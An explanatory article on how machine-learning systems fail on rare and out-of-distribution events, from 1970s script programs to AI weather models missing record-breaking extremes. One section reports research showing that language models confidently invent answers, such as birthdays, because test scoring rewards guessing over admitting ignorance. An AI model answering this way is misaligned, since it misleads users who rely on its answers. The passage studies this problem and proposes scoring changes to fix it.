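# How AI systems trained on typical events fail on rare ones, and why people have to repair them

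## What counts as a rare or unfamiliar event for a trained system?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Weather forecasts, hospital software, driverless cars and chatbots now depend on it. These systems usually do well in situations that resemble their examples. Since before machine learning became successful, people have worried about how such systems handle other situations, such as a storm beyond any on record or a mattress lying across a motorway. A common claim is that trained systems fail on such events and that people then have to put things right. Testing this claim requires distinguishing the several situations that the word "unusual" covers, because they have different causes and remedies.

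In a typical restaurant visit, the guests arrive, sit down, order, eat, pay and leave. Suppose an owner wants software that predicts what a party will do next, so that the kitchen can prepare. Engineers collect records of past visits. From each record they take an input, x (the hour, the size of the party, and what it has done so far), and a correct answer, y (what it did next). The program starts with arbitrary internal numbers, called parameters, which it uses to turn x into a guess about y. A training procedure compares each guess with the recorded answer and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, going through the records repeatedly. The resulting parameters fit past visits well on average.

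That procedure uses only past visits, so using the program on tonight's guests means assuming that tonight's visits come from the same source as the recorded ones and in the same proportions. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption and observe that developers often make it for training, testing and operation. Engineers normally hold back some records to test the finished program, but those records come from the same restaurant in the same months as the training records. A high score on them is therefore good evidence of how the program will handle similar visits, but weak evidence of how it will handle different ones.

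The training distribution is the range of situations the training examples were drawn from, along with how often each occurs. It can include situations that don't appear in the examples. If one visit in 10,000 ends with a guest fainting, fainting is part of the distribution, but a collection of 1,000 visits has roughly a 90% chance of not including it.

### Rare events, new events and lasting change

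The fainting guest is a rare event, which means the training distribution includes events of that kind, but very few of them. If a customer sends a delivery robot to collect and pay for dinner, and all the records date from before such robots existed, that is an out-of-distribution (OOD) event, a kind that the training distribution did not contain. An "anomaly" is any event that departs markedly from the usual pattern, whether rare or OOD.

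Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They point out that an anomaly may come from a sparse region of the training distribution, without any change in the distribution itself. One of their examples of an out-of-distribution input is a photograph of an airplane given to a program that classifies cats and dogs. The program can only answer "cat" or "dog", and may give either wrong answer with high confidence. The same program might also misclassify a photograph of a very uncommon dog breed, but in that case "dog" would be correct, and training on more photographs of the breed would help.

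In practice, rare events are sometimes classed as OOD. Hodge and colleagues describe a traffic sign that appears in only a few training images, and they call it OOD with respect to the model because the model may not have learned it. By the definitions above, it is a rare event, because the source of the images contained it. They contrast it with a Chinese sign in front of a car built for the European market, which falls outside the operational design domain, the set of conditions for which the developers have to show that the car is safe. The stricter usage matters in practice because collecting more European images can fix the model's failures on the uncommon sign but not on the Chinese one.

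A distribution shift is a lasting change in the situations that reach the system, whereas rare and OOD events are temporary. Examples are a restaurant turning into a cafeteria, or the pandemic changing everyday behaviour for months. Statisticians classify shifts by which part of the relation between x and y has changed.

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes while the right answer for any given input, p(y|x), stays the same. For example, a university opens next door to the restaurant, and parties of eight start to arrive at ten at night. These parties behave as they always did, but they used to be rare. The program may make more errors because its training records included few such parties, so training did little to correct its mistakes on them. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.

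In label shift, the frequencies of the answers, p(y), change, but the distribution of inputs for each answer, p(x|y), stays the same. For example, a camera over the counter might have to tell soup from stew, where a bowl of soup is twice as likely as a bowl of stew to produce a murky brown picture. When the engineers gathered the training pictures, the kitchen sold nine stews for every soup, so the odds that a murky bowl held soup were 2 × 1/9, a probability of about 18%, and "stew" was the sensible answer. Then the chef improved the soup and the two sold equally. The odds of soup rose to 2 to 1, or 67%, so "stew" was now usually wrong for a murky bowl, even though both dishes looked the same as before. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with an entirely new class, which is the limiting case because its frequency rises from zero. No training picture shows a new dish, so the first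 bowl of it is also an OOD event.

In concept drift, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift, the inputs stay the same but the right answer for them, p(y|x), changes. For example, the restaurant's till applies lunch prices until three o'clock, and the owner moves the limit to two. The same guests order the same food at half past two, but the correct bill is now different. In practice, concept drift seldom occurs alone. Within a month some regulars would be eating earlier, which would add a covariate shift.

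### Scripts, and a program that ran out of them

The restaurant visit was already a standard example in the 1970s, when Roger Schank and Robert Abelson tried to give computers everyday knowledge by writing it down. Schank's *Using Knowledge to Understand* defined a script as a predetermined causal chain of events that describes how a familiar situation normally goes. The customer's restaurant script has four scenes (entering, ordering, eating and exiting), and each action sets up the conditions for the next. Eating and paying define the visit, and the other actions can vary.

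Scripts were useful because stories leave much out. When someone reports that John ordered a sandwich and left a large tip, listeners assume that he ate the sandwich, and a program with a restaurant script can make the same inference. Bower, Black and Turner (1979) describe Schank and Abelson's 1977 version of script theory as a partial solution to the problem of expanding an abbreviated text.

A script can handle many mishaps if its writers foresaw them. *Understanding Connected Text*, a set of University of Pittsburgh course slides, reproduces a story given to SAM, a script program from Schank's group. In the story, the restaurant is out of hot dogs, the hamburger arrives burnt, and John walks out. When asked whether John paid the check, SAM answered no, because the overdone hamburger had made him angry. The story was routine input for SAM, presumably because the script already had a branch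 for such events.

Schank and Abelson knew that scripts could not handle events they had no branch for. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (1975), they kept scripts for mundane situations and proposed "plans", general knowledge about goals and the ways to reach them, for novel ones. In *Plans*, they conceded that nobody could write every possible script, whereas people do deal with situations they have never encountered.

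Gerald DeJong, a doctoral student of Schank's at Yale, tested scripts on real input with FRUMP, a program that skimmed stories straight from the United Press International news wire. *Skimming Stories in Real Time* (DeJong, 1979) lists the program's 48 "sketchy scripts", simplified scripts for events such as earthquakes, kidnappings and diplomatic meetings. FRUMP selected a script from clues in the text, filled in the blanks and printed a summary. In November 1978 the wire carried a report that Leonid Brezhnev had told visiting American senators about a Soviet neutron bomb test. FRUMP's summary read "Russian bombers have attacked Russia", because its only script that could account for a bombing was the one for war. The developers added a script for weapons tests and the vocabulary it needed, and FRUMP summarized the story correctly on the second run.

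FRUMP misread a March 1979 story about a girdle designer who was planning a comeback after pantyhose had "killed her business". It reported that she was dead. DeJong concluded that adding a script would not help here, because a person writing scripts could not easily anticipate such a story. He thought the solution was a more flexible program that worked from plans, but none was robust enough yet.

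DeJong also logged a full day of the wire, 5 April 1979. It carried 368 items, of which 121 were news stories that a script could in principle handle. FRUMP had the right script for 29 of those and processed 11 of the 29 correctly. DeJong thought the day had unusually few suitable stories, and he traced more of the errors to missing vocabulary than to missing scripts. In *Where's the AI?*, Schank (1991) recalled a success rate of about 75% within the program's domains, about twice the rate in DeJong's log (11 of 29, or 38%). DeJong's count is the better evidence because he broke the errors down by cause.

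FRUMP had no training distribution, and the nearest equivalent was the list of situations its developers had thought of. Even so, its mistake about the neutron bomb closely resembles the cat-and-dog program's mistake about the airplane. Each program gave a definite answer from a set of familiar ones that did not include the correct answer.

### Cases on the border

Definitions like these work well for robots and airplanes but are harder to apply to heavy rain. Hodge and colleagues count rain or fog beyond the maximum that designers anticipated among the causes of covariate shift, even though rain itself is familiar. Similarly, the restaurant might have 300 guests on a Saturday when the busiest evening in the training distribution had 120. This is an ordinary kind of evening, but with far more guests than in any the program was fitted to. It is sensible to call the evening OOD with respect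 to the number of guests and normal in other respects. If the distribution had included a few nights with 300 guests, this one would be rare but not OOD. Record-breaking weather is also familiar in kind but outside the training range in amount. It is a fair test of a trained system because a relation that holds within the range of the examples may or may not continue beyond it.

Familiar parts can also appear in a new combination. In one of Schank's examples, a man wants to become chief supervisor at his plant and decides to get some arsenic. Ambition and poison are both common in stories, but Schank argued that it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to have a ready-made script for wanting to be a supervisor. He thought readers can still follow the story because the situation is not entirely new. The man might as well want to be king, since both are forms of the same general goal, power,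 and readers know a group of plans for reaching it. Whether the story counts as OOD therefore depends on the level of description, because its motives and objects are in the distribution but its sequence of events is not. A program that stores whole sequences has nothing to match the story with, while one that stores the pieces and a way to join them may have no trouble.

Some events are new in one place and common elsewhere. Schank (1980), in *Language and Memory*, mentions a Boston restaurant, Legal Seafood, where customers paid before they ate. This broke the order of the standard restaurant script but was normal to regulars. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to the UK, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ from what its designers expected. An event is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a particular training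 distribution, so we can't say whether it is OOD without specifying the system. Because the imported car will stay in the UK, its owner has to deal with a lasting distribution shift rather than a single unusual event.

By 1980 Schank no longer believed that people store whole scripts in memory. He proposed that they assemble scripts when needed from smaller pieces that many situations share, such as a waiting-room scene that fits both the dentist and the doctor. On this view, a customer who knows McDonald's can manage a first visit to Burger King because it reminds them of McDonald's and they apply the same expectations. If that is right, how unfamiliar an event is depends partly on how finely past experience is divided into such pieces.

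### What human repair covers

Human repair is any work people do because a system has failed on an anomaly, and it takes three forms. In immediate guidance, a person answers the system's question or tells it what to do next while the event is still going on. In physical retrieval, someone goes to the machine and moves it, as when a waiter carries a stalled serving robot back to the kitchen. Guidance and retrieval resolve the current case but don't by themselves change the system. Engineering work comes later and changes the system through new examples, retraining or rewritten rules, so that the same event causes less trouble next time.

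Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan for repair before release. Their lifecycle includes an update strategy that sets out how to respond immediately to an alert, assess its impact and correct the fault. This strategy depends on something raising the alert, and detection is also difficult.

Fixing one failure at a time can make repair look easier than it is. FRUMP needed one new script and a few words of vocabulary to deal with the neutron bomb. But its sponsor in the Defense Department wanted a program it could use, and Schank recalls that his laboratory had to hire people to code more knowledge into it. After a year, FRUMP was only slightly more robust. A successor, ATRANS, did go into service, but in a far narrower domain, reading the messages international banks use to transfer money. It took about thirty man-years to make ATRANS work, and the programmers spent much of that time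 on details such as the abbreviations of bank names.

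## Why does training on typical events leave a system weak on rare ones?

FRUMP misread the story about the neutron bomb because nobody had written the script it needed. Trained systems don't use scripts, so their trouble with rare events has other causes. Five are well studied, and a short mathematical argument supports each. A larger model or more training examples can fix one cause without fixing another.

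### Rare errors barely change the average

Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong a guess is, averaged over all the examples. If an event has probability q, and the model's loss is R on that event and S on everything else, the average loss is

(1 − q) × S + q × R

Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and a model's loss is 5 on that event and 0.1 on everything else. The average loss is about 0.1005, and the rare event contributes 0.5% of it. Learning to handle the event as well as any other would lower the average by 0.00049. Reducing the loss on ordinary cases by 1% would lower it by 0.001, about twice as much. If the model can't do both, training favours the improvement on ordinary cases, even when the rare event is a child running into the road, unless engineers have made the loss reflect the harm of an accident.

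Limited capacity is one reason a model can't learn both typical and rare cases. Gu, Lyu and colleagues showed this in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) using language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict the next word of a text. They wrote short biographies of 320,000 invented people, with details such as birth date, university and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. The biographies made up a fifth of the mixture, but each one was a tiny part of it. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of the facts, even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times in training. Accuracy was also near zero for larger models below a threshold size, but jumped to more than 60% above it.

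Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. Its capacity is limited, and training fills it with whatever lowers the average loss most per unit of capacity. Patterns in web text recur constantly, so the model learns them first. It can memorize more facts if it is larger or if each fact appears more often. When the researchers removed a random part of the biographies, so that the rest appeared more often, the model memorized more people in total.

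The obvious change of objective is to count rare examples more heavily, for instance by multiplying the loss on the 1-in-10,000 event by 10,000. This works less well than it should. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that such weights influence a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades once the network can classify all its training examples correctly. Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, traced the problem to the shape of the usual loss functions. For an example that lies a distance m on the correct side of the boundary between two classes, these losses shrink roughly like e^(−m). A weight w turns this into

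w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

which is the loss of an unweighted example lying ln w closer to the boundary. For a weight of 10,000 that is a shift of only 9.2. A large network can keep increasing its distances by scaling up its parameters, and eventually 9.2 hardly matters. If the loss instead falls like 1/m, a weight of w has the same effect as dividing the distance by w, which matters however large the distances become. Wang and Chatterji found that losses of this second shape restored the effect of the weights.

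A network may also contain more information about rare classes than its answers show. *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) studies image collections where a few classes have most of the pictures. Common classes supply more of the adjustments during training, which biases the final layer, the part that turns the network's internal description of a picture into a class. The paper examines how much accuracy on rare classes is still latent in that description. Engineers could recover any such accuracy by retraining only the last layer, without a larger network.

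Ordinary testing hides the problem because the test examples have the same proportions as the training examples. Suppose 99% of cases belong to a common class and 1% to a rare one. A program that is right on 99% of the common cases and none of the rare ones has an overall accuracy of about 98%. Researchers who work on rare classes therefore often use a balanced test, which gives every class equal probability, as *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) does. The same program scores 49.5% on a balanced test.

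*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) goes further. For systems that run hospitals, power grids or supply chains, it proposes that engineers choose the rule that performs best when an adversary picks the worst conditions from a permitted set, rather than the rule that performs best on average. The article is conceptual and does not establish how much everyday performance this would sacrifice.

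### A forecast that describes neither outcome

Many systems predict a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, and their engineers often use the squared error as the loss. Let Y be the temperature that will occur, μ its mean and x the forecast. The error Y − x is the sum of Y − μ and μ − x. Squaring the sum and averaging over the possible temperatures gives

E[(Y − x)²] = E[(Y − μ)²] + (μ − x)²

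because the cross term contains the average of Y − μ, which is zero. The forecast has no influence on the first part, which is the variance of the weather itself. The second part vanishes only when x = μ. A program that minimizes squared error therefore learns the conditional mean, the average of all the outcomes that could follow the input it has received.

Suppose this morning's measurements are compatible with a 95% chance of 30 degrees and a 5% chance of 42. The mean is 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 42 = 30.6 degrees, a temperature that will not occur. A model trained to minimize squared error will still learn to forecast it, because its expected squared error is 6.84, against 7.2 for a forecast of 30 and 136.8 for a forecast of 42. If the city issues a heat warning when the forecast passes 40, it needs the chance of 42 degrees to be above 83%. It gets no warning on days when the chance is 20%,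 50% or 80%, and over a summer the model forecasts fewer hot days than occur. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of underprediction in AI weather models. Training on absolute error doesn't help, because the best forecast is then the median, which here is 30 degrees, the same as if 42 were impossible.

On a weather map the same arithmetic blurs storms. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, explain that a forecast with the right storm in the wrong place pays twice under squared error, once for the place the storm hit and once for the place it missed. Forecasting a weaker storm is cheaper. If the true values have a standard deviation of 1, and the forecasts have a standard deviation of σ and a correlation of ρ with the truth, the expected squared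 error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is lowest at σ = ρ. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast that varies as much as real weather scores 0.80, and one that varies only 60% as much scores 0.64. Training thus rewards the model for damping whatever it can't predict well.

More examples of the same kind, or a larger model, would only bring the forecast closer to 30.6. New measurements could help if they distinguished the two kinds of morning, because the model could then forecast a separate mean for each. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (Garg, Gergel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI weather models of very different designs and found that every design trained on squared error lost fine detail. It concluded that the choice of loss function, training strategy and data matters more than network design.

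Changing the objective can improve forecasts of extremes. Subich and colleagues briefly retrained GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, with a loss that scores the strength of weather features separately from their position. The retraining took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics chip. It improved the effective resolution, roughly the size of the smallest features the model renders realistically, from 1,250 km to 160 km. Forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds improved too. However, a sharper forecast still predicts only one outcome, which in the temperature example would usually be 30. Other models produce many different forecasts for the same day, so about one in twenty can show 42.

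### The curse of rarity

Even when the loss function gives rare events enough weight, the system has few examples of them to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this scarcity makes the learning signal noisy as well as weak.

Training usually processes examples in batches. It computes a gradient for each example, which measures how a small change in each parameter would alter the objective, and then adjusts the parameters using the batch's average gradient. Let Y be one component of the gradient for a random example, with mean μ. Let B be the set of critical events, such as crashes and near misses, and ρ their probability. Liu and Feng compare two estimates of μ. The full estimate averages Y over the whole batch. The filtered estimate does the same, but sets Y to zero for every example outside B.

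They make two assumptions. One is that the gradients of ordinary examples cancel out on average, so that both estimates are right on average. The other is that Y² is on average as large for critical events as for ordinary ones. Writing 1_B for a quantity that equals 1 for critical events and 0 otherwise, the variance per example of the filtered estimate is

E[Y² × 1_B] − μ² = ρE[Y²] − μ² ≤ ρ(E[Y²] − μ²)

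and the last expression is ρ times the variance of the full estimate. Leaving the ordinary examples in therefore multiplies the variance by at least 1/ρ. Liu and Feng (2022), in a preprint of nearly the same title, give one in a million as a typical value of ρ, which makes the factor a million.

A toy case shows how ordinary examples add noise that hides the signal from rare ones. Suppose critical events have probability 1 in 10,000 and a gradient of +1, while ordinary examples have gradients of +1 or −1 with equal chance. The mean gradient is 0.0001. A batch of 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing no critical event, so most batches push the parameter up or down at random. If the estimate includes every gradient, its typical error shrinks to the size of the mean only after 100 million examples. If the gradients from ordinary examples are filtered out by setting them to zero, this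 takes only 10,000 examples, of which on average one is critical.

The many variables in a traffic scene add to the difficulty. If ten conditions, such as the light, the road surface and a cyclist's behaviour, could each take ten values, there would be ten billion combinations, and two dangerous situations would seldom be closely alike. According to Liu and Feng, common cases in safety-critical driving perception often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually handle ratios of less than a thousand to one. The shortage gets worse as cars become safer, because they meet fewer critical events to learn from.

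The factor of 1/ρ is probably too pessimistic for much real training, because the two assumptions seldom hold together. Liu and Feng defend the assumption about Y² mainly for the start of training, when the parameters are random. But in ordinary supervised training, the gradients of ordinary examples tend to cancel only after the model has learned those examples, and by then each gradient is small and adds less noise. Liu and Feng say they chose both assumptions to keep the analysis clean.

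Adding more ordinary driving helps slowly, because the variance falls only in proportion to the number of examples. Concentrating on critical events helps much more, if engineers can identify them. According to the 2022 preprint, crashes alone are not enough, because the program must also see near misses in which the car did the right thing. In *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024) filtered out obviously safe cases in stages, starting from imbalances above 10,000 to one, and predicted failures better than standard methods did. They tested this on a simulated lunar lander and a simulated walking robot, both far simpler than a street. The biography results of Gu and colleagues also favour concentration over volume, although the limit there was capacity rather than noise.

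Model size does not appear in the theorem, so making a model larger does not directly change the variance. A larger model might need fewer rare examples if it had learned something relevant elsewhere. Liu and Feng note that people learn to drive in under a hundred hours, and suggest that models trained on large amounts of text and images could reason about unfamiliar scenes in a similar way.

### Shortcuts, and confidence far from the data

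Besides learning too little about rare events, a model can learn something false about them. Suppose the restaurant's program can predict a busy evening from either a full car park or the number of bookings. The car park gives the right prediction on 99% of evenings and the wrong one on the other 1%, when there is a concert across the street. Bookings give the wrong prediction on 2% of evenings, whether or not there is a concert. If the program can use only one cue, training selects the car park because its error rate is lower, and the program is then wrong on every concert night. Training favours a shortcut in this way whenever the shortcut fails less often overall than a rule that also works on rare events.

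More records from the same restaurant would not change either percentage. A larger model could use both cues and learn the exception if the records included enough concert nights. If they include none, the car park looks like a perfect cue, and no objective computed from those records alone can show that it is the less reliable one. Someone has to supply that knowledge from outside the records or collect different data.

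Rare classes are especially prone to accidental shortcuts. If half of a restaurant's plates are blue, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all four photographs of a seldom-ordered dish show a blue plate, and a program may then learn that blue means that dish. With a hundred photographs, the coincidence is practically impossible. *OFBD* (2026), a paper on removing the influence of backgrounds in image recognition, argues that the expected gap between the backgrounds in a sample of N pictures and those in a perfectly balanced collection is at most of the order of 1/√N. Up to a constant, that limit is 0.01 for 10,000 pictures and 0.2 for 25. A higher limit does not prove that the gap is larger, but sampling error usually shrinks as samples grow. The paper changes the training so that the network attends to the object, with extra correction for rare classes.

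Researchers disagree about whether size makes networks more prone to shortcuts. An earlier hypothesis held that networks with more parameters than they need overfit to shortcuts, but *Importance Tempering* (2022) reports a result that contradicts it.

A program that has learned a wrong rule would do less harm if it reported low confidence in unfamiliar situations, but the standard way of calculating probabilities can make it more confident there. A simple classifier adds up the evidence for one class into a score s and converts the score to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose all the training examples had scores between −3 and 3. A score of 3 gives a probability of 95%, while an input far outside the training data, with a score of 10, gets 99.995%. The probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between the classes, not on whether any training examples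 were nearby. The probabilities of the known classes must also add up to one, so a program trained only on cats and dogs can classify an airplane as a dog with near certainty.

When a system predicts a quantity, the corresponding problem is that it underestimates extremes. Garg and colleagues derive a bound implying that AI weather models underestimate record-breaking events by an amount that grows in proportion to how far the event exceeds the record.

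One form of overconfidence in language models comes partly from the training data and partly from how models are graded. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with over 600 billion parameters, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only learn it from the training text. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a text is a standard estimate of how often one would come across a fact the text lacks. Kalai and colleagues use this estimate to show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect a model of any size to invent at least 20% of birthdays after its initial training. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about things that don't exist, found that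 they treat these much like rare concepts, about which they often make things up.

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right then earns p points on average, so even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues want to change the scoring of the main tests. If a wrong answer lost one point, a guess would earn p − (1 − p) points on average, so guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 50% sure.

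### When one mistake leads to the next

A car or a robot makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the situation it meets next. Engineers often train such systems by imitation learning, in which the program learns to copy recorded actions of an expert. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that small errors can then become expensive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

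J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

Here J is the total cost over T steps, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and ε is the learner's average error rate in the situations the expert encounters.

If a system has an average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps and each error ruins only its own step, the expected number of ruined steps is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. If the first error also ruins every later step, the expected number can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10. This worst case occurs when the system has a 10% chance of an error at the first step and no chance later, which gives 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the chance of an error is the same at every step, the expected number is about 4.9. Doubling the length of the task at the same average error rate raises the worst case from 10 to 40.

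One error can have such consequences because the expert's records show good driving and hardly ever a car sliding towards a ditch. A learner that drifts that way enters situations outside its training distribution, where the rate of 0.001 no longer applies. A system can therefore create its own OOD event on an ordinary day. A rare event on the road can also start the drift by causing the first mistake.

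More recordings of the same kind reduce ε, but the extra cost can still grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues proposed letting the learner drive, recording where it ends up, and asking the expert what to do there. If the learner then has an error rate of ε in the situations it actually reaches, and the expert could recover from any single mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the total extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 1, the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. The improvement disappears if mistakes can't be repaired, because u can then be as large as T. The method also needs an expert to answer questions throughout training.

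*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even one that can query the expert. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that changing the training objective is enough to avoid it under certain conditions. They used a logarithmic loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the learner gave to the expert's action, so a p of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1 and a p of 0.001 gives a loss of 6.9. The learner's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to T, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner uses the same rule at every step, and the model can represent the expert's behaviour.

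Those results apply to choices from a list, such as moves in a game. A steering angle, by contrast, can be slightly off at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this kind of error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An error that grew by 10% a step would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. This can happen even in systems that settle by themselves after a disturbance, if the learner's rule is smooth and deterministic. In those systems, designers can avoid the growth by using a richer kind of rule, such as one that commits to several actions at a time, or recordings that cover a wide enough spread of situations. If the physical system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid it in general.

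Language models have a version of this problem. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes t steps without error with probability p^t, or 90% for 100 steps at p = 0.999. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether p stays constant. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, had them keep a running total as words came up, and planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong totals the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters did well with a long, correct record, but they too became less accurate when it contained errors. Versions of the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering were just as accurate when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be because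 training rewarded these models for completing tasks, or because they worked out each turn without looking back at their earlier answers.

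## Do AI weather models fail on record-breaking weather?

Weather forecasting is a good test of how much these weaknesses matter in practice. Most AI weather models learn from the same archive, ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Researchers can therefore look up the hottest temperature in a model's training data for any place. New records are common enough for researchers to count them, and global warming is making heat records more common. Physics-based forecasts for the same days show how predictable each event was.

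A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the equations of motion to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. Those equations don't change when the temperature passes the highest on record. An AI weather model uses a similar grid, but it has learned from past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over six or twelve hours, and it repeats that step to forecast several days ahead. AI models still depend on physics-based systems for their training data and generally for their starting conditions (*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, 2026).

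AI models now outperform physics-based models on most measures of average performance. GraphCast, for example, beat ECMWF's main physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. The evidence on extremes is mixed. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and found that AI models were usually better at forecasting temperature extremes and the paths of tropical cyclones, but worse at forecasting the intensity of the strongest events. Only a handful of the studies covered record-breaking events, and physics-based models did better in most of those. The review excluded preprints, including two from October 2026 with results more favourable to AI.

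### Training without the strongest cyclones

Researchers can test extrapolation by deleting a class of events from a model's training data and checking whether the model can still forecast it. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, an AI model that takes relatively little compute to train. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. Normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa).

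The researchers deleted every global snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the top three on the hurricane scale. As a control, they deleted a random quarter of the data but kept the strong cyclones. For two more versions, they deleted strong cyclones only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. With the full archive, this made five training sets. They trained five models on each and tested all 25 on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

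One of the 20 was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. Each version of FourCastNet produced 255 forecasts of Lee, using five models and 51 slightly different starting conditions. In almost all the forecasts from the full and control versions, Lee's pressure fell below 970 hPa, although about a day late. In the forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones, Lee first weakened and then stayed above 980 hPa, the pressure of a moderate Category 3 storm, for all five days. The results for the other storms were similar. Even when a forecast started after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, the version trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would weaken back towards the range in its training data.

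The output contained no sign that these forecasts were wrong. The failure didn't show in average scores either, because the version trained without strong cyclones was as accurate as the others on global weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong ones. The control version did about as well as the full one, so the smaller amount of training data can't explain the failure.

The training data still included many storms from outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. But those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat released when water vapour condenses. The relation between pressure and wind differs too, and Sun and colleagues think this is why the other storms didn't help.

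Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. The versions trained without strong cyclones from one ocean still forecast that the test storms there would intensify, and many of the forecasts went well below 970 hPa. The version trained without strong cyclones from the western Pacific did about as well as the full version on 3 of the 13 test storms there. It did worse on the rest, possibly because it had fewer strong cyclones to learn from, since about half of them occur in the western Pacific.

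The test was demanding because the model had to get from 988 hPa to below 970, and many real records exceed the old one by much less. Sun and colleagues also tested only one model and one kind of event. They expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation because those models learn in much the same way, but they call this speculation.

Rain in Dubai in 2024 provided a natural test of whether AI weather models can learn from other regions. According to Messori and colleagues, the rainfall was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data, yet GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, by Sun, Hassanzadeh and two other researchers, attributes this success to similar weather elsewhere in the training data and calls the effect "translocation". One storm can't establish the cause, but the explanation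 fits the results from the two oceans.

### A quarter of a million records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied records broken in real weather, whereas deleting data tests a model in an artificial situation. They divided all land except Antarctica into 244,450 grid cells. For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest temperature, the lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then checked every cell twice a day throughout 2020 and found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

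About one in 1,100 of the cases checked was a heat record. These records came from far fewer separate weather events, because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring grid cells and on several days.

Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four are deterministic, so each gives a single forecast without probabilities. Over all cases, the AI models generally had smaller errors than HRES, except for Pangu-Weather on temperature. But HRES did better on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (the time between making a forecast and the moment it is for). The gap was largest at short lead times. Data from 2018 showed the same pattern.

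The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an implicit "soft cap" near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES's errors grew much less. The AI models tended to go wrong on the same events, so averaging their forecasts would probably not help much.

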